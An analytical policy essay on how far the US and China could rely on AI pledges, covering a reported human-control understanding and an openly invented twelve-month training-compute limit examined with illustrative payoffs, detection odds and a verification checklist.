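The other side might not recognise even that breach, because it would see the missiles or the cyberattack but not who or what had ordered them. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese security experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

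The understanding could make those minutes slightly better or worse. If an American system attacked a Chinese network by mistake, Washington could not blame the machine without admitting that no human had been involved. That discourages carelessness, but it also gives Washington a reason to hide the malfunction when Beijing most needs to hear about it. A written version should exempt malfunctions if the government responsible reports them at once and shuts the system down.

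### Why both governments would probably keep it

A state would be tempted to break the pledge in a war that favoured the faster side. If an enemy were jamming communications, a commander who waited for a human to approve each target might lose ships. But the narrower of Bessent's two versions covers only the launch of a major operation, and leaders rarely have to make that decision in seconds. The main exception is a response to incoming nuclear missiles.

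Both governments also have their own reasons to keep humans in charge. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, finds that both worry about AI's possible role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could worsen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party. The party depends on its command of the army, so it has little reason to let software start a war.

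These motives may last for some time. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, because they benefit from it only after working it into their training, doctrine and routines. An agreement reached now would therefore cover capabilities that will still be changing for years. This argument is more convincing for the decision to go to war than for targeting, since Lonergan points to AI tools already used on battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East.

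The other supports are weak. Neither government has put up anything it would lose by breaking its word. Bessent's interview makes it slightly harder for the United States to back out, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not commit China to anything. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version, Trump proposes closer cooperation on "super intelligence", but not on weapons. A breach that nobody can prove would do little damage to either state's reputation. If the other state retaliated by letting its own machines decide, an accidental war would become more likely for both.

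Experts had expected little more from the year's earlier understandings. In May, Semafor found that even supporters of a US-China channel on AI were wary of trusting China, while sceptics thought talks could backfire. Chinese experts were more hopeful but still cautious, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said afterwards that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts expected modest steps at most, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

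Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan classed the September arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. The Shenzhen understanding also calls for restraint, but without verification it will probably work much the same way.

### How far to rely on the understanding

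The understanding is credible as a promise that neither government will choose to let a machine start a major war, because both would probably avoid this anyway. For the same reason, the promise adds little. It is not credible as a limit on how AI systems select targets once a war has begun.

Therefore, if either side plans to automate its decision to go to war because it fears the other will do so first, it could safely drop that plan. In a crisis, each side could also treat a strange attack as a possible malfunction and ask about it before responding, as long as its forces could survive the wait. Each should keep protecting its command networks, maintaining its ability to retaliate after an attack, gathering intelligence on the other side's AI weapons, and training to face an enemy whose machines choose targets.

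Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. They could each publish the same one-sentence statement there, renouncing AI control over nuclear launches. Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

### A twelve-month limit on training

Now suppose the two governments publish this text, which is invented, as are all the payoffs and probabilities below:

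"From 1 January to 31 December 2027, neither the United States nor China will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. The limit covers every stage of training and any computing rented abroad. It renews each year unless either state gives six months' notice."

The wording is good because it has a number, a date and a clear scope. The clause on renting matters because Chinese organisations can rent chips in other countries' data centres, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November, as AsiaOne reports. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier, the limit would be six times looser by the end of the year. The parties could accept that, but should lower the limit if they renew it.

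Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, this pledge would tempt both sides to cheat from the first day. Even a state that did not want to dominate anyone might cheat because it feared that its rival was cheating. Trump has said that "Whoever wins with AI wins." According to ABC News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned when he announced a slowdown in September that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. If so, the limit would hold back the United States more than China, and Washington would have more reason to break it.

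As before, A is the state that might cheat and B is the state deciding whether to rely on the pledge. Each government has to do the calculation from B's position.

| Step | Illustrative assumption |
|---|---|
| Temptation | If A cheats unnoticed for all twelve months, A gains V_D = 50 and B loses V_B = 100. Both amounts build up evenly, month by month. |
| Costs | A keeps chips worth 20 in a third country, which seizes them after a breach. |
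| Checking | B has a 40 percent chance of detecting a breach. It does so six months after the breach begins and resumes its own training at once, so A's lead stops growing. |
| Reputation | A known breach costs A 20. |
| Reciprocity | After a breach B refuses to renew, which costs A 10. |
| War | A preventive war costs each side *c* = 10. |

A's total forfeit *m* is therefore 50. The earlier detection formula let a cheat keep its whole gain even after discovery. Here B's response stops A's lead partway, so let *s* be the share of the lead that A has by then. On average, cheating brings A

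V_D − *d* × [(1 − *s*) × V_D + *m*]

which is 50 − 0.4 × (25 + 50) = 20. Cheating pays, so the pledge as drafted is not credible. It would deter only a state that stood to gain less than 25 from a year of cheating.

If B pauses its programme and A cheats, B loses 80 on average. B would still do better to wait than to start a war if the chance of a breach were at most 10/80, or 12.5 percent. That chance is 7.9 percent after a year by the earlier figures for aggressive leaders, but those figures leave out states that would cheat from fear. If B estimated the total chance of a breach at 20 percent, it would lose 16 on average by relying on the pledge. War still would not make sense, because B could refuse to pause.

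### Which change helps most

The next table improves one feature at a time by a factor of two and leaves the others alone.

| Change | What A gains by cheating | What B loses if A cheats anyway | Change needed to deter A without any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | |
| Detection probability from 40 to 80 percent | −10 | 60 | 67 percent |
| Forfeit from 50 to 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Term from twelve months to six | 5 | 50 | Less than five months |
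| Detection delay from six months to three | 15 | 70 | No delay is short enough |

Better detection helps most and is the only one of these changes that deters A with some margin. B would need three independent detection methods as good as the first, because two would catch only 64 percent of breaches. All three would have to work against hidden data centres.

Doubling the forfeit only just works. A drafter can't easily double the value A puts on its reputation or on renewal, so the chips held abroad would have to be worth 70 instead of 20. An honest A would also lose more if B wrongly accused it.

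Shortening the term reduces the lead A can build, but also gives both sides less time to make AI safer. Faster detection helps little because A still has a 60 percent chance of never being detected.

That last result depends on A's lead growing evenly. Suppose instead that A gets the whole 50 when its training run finishes, after four months. If B takes six months to detect the run, it cannot stop it in time, and cheating brings A 30 on average. Doubling the detection probability, doubling the forfeit or halving the delay would each cut this to 10, but halving the term would not help. To deter A, B would need to catch half of all breaches if the delay were three months, and all of them if it were six. B should therefore look first for ways to find more breaches, and then for ways to find them before a training run can finish.

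The date A gets its chips back also matters. Suppose detection is 80 percent likely and A's lead again grows evenly, but the host returns the chips on 31 December. A could start cheating in July, knowing that B would discover nothing until the host had returned the chips and the pledge had been renewed. Even if B then ended the renewed pledge, A would risk only 30 and would gain 25 − 0.8 × 30 = 1. Even this small gain undoes the deterrent. The host should keep the chips until at least the middle of 2028, when a breach from December 2027 would come to light. Patell and Guest suggest the alternative of returning such deposits a fixed time after the depositor's AI reaches an agreed level of development, which would give the other side time to catch up or negotiate.

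### How far to rely on the limit

B should keep training its own models, because the limit as drafted would not justify a pause. B could put off sabotage or an attack if it thought the chance of a breach was below 12.5 percent.

With an 80 percent chance of detection and a properly timed deposit, the pledge would deter any state that stood to gain less than about 67 from breaking it. If B sees a 5 percent chance that A would gain more than that, B's expected loss from relying on the pledge would be 3. B could then stop its own training runs above the limit if a year's pause were worth more than 3 to it. It could also put aside its plans for sabotage during the term.

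B should keep its chips installed, its research teams together and a large training run ready to start within weeks. If B needed six months to resume training, A would have a full year's lead before B's response had any effect, and A would gain 10 by cheating instead of losing 10. B's readiness helps deter A, but it would also let B break its pledge faster, so B should let A's inspectors see the idle machines.

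### Checklist for judging a pledge

Warning signs often appear in routine contacts before anyone finds a breach. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier US-China talks, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through.

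A single warning sign may have an innocent explanation, such as a change of staff. Before signing, the government relying on the pledge should decide which precautions it will restore if a warning sign appears and the other side cannot explain it by an agreed date.

| Step | Questions to ask before relying on the pledge | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Have both governments published the same text? Can each name an act that would break it? When does it end? | Officials redefine a key term, or one government stops mentioning the pledge. |
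| Temptation | When would a breach pay most? Would the promiser hold back even without a pledge? | One side pulls far ahead, a likely successor campaigns against the pledge, or a state prepares for the forbidden act. |
| Costs | What would the promiser lose, and who would take it? Would the loss still hurt on the last day? | The promiser asks for its deposit early, or the deposit loses most of its value. |
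| Checking | How likely is the recipient to find a breach at an undeclared site? Would it find out before the breach had paid off? | Inspectors wait longer for access, chips disappear from the register, or a site uses power that nobody can explain. |
| Reputation | Who would learn of a breach, and does the promiser still need their trust? | Leaders start preparing excuses, such as unsupported claims that the other side is cheating. |
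| Reciprocity | What can the recipient take back, and how quickly? Which agency must answer a complaint, and by when? | One side misses meetings or leaves complaints unanswered. |
| Reliance | What exactly will the recipient stop doing? Could it start again in time? | Teams break up or equipment ages, so that restarting would take longer than the warning allows. |
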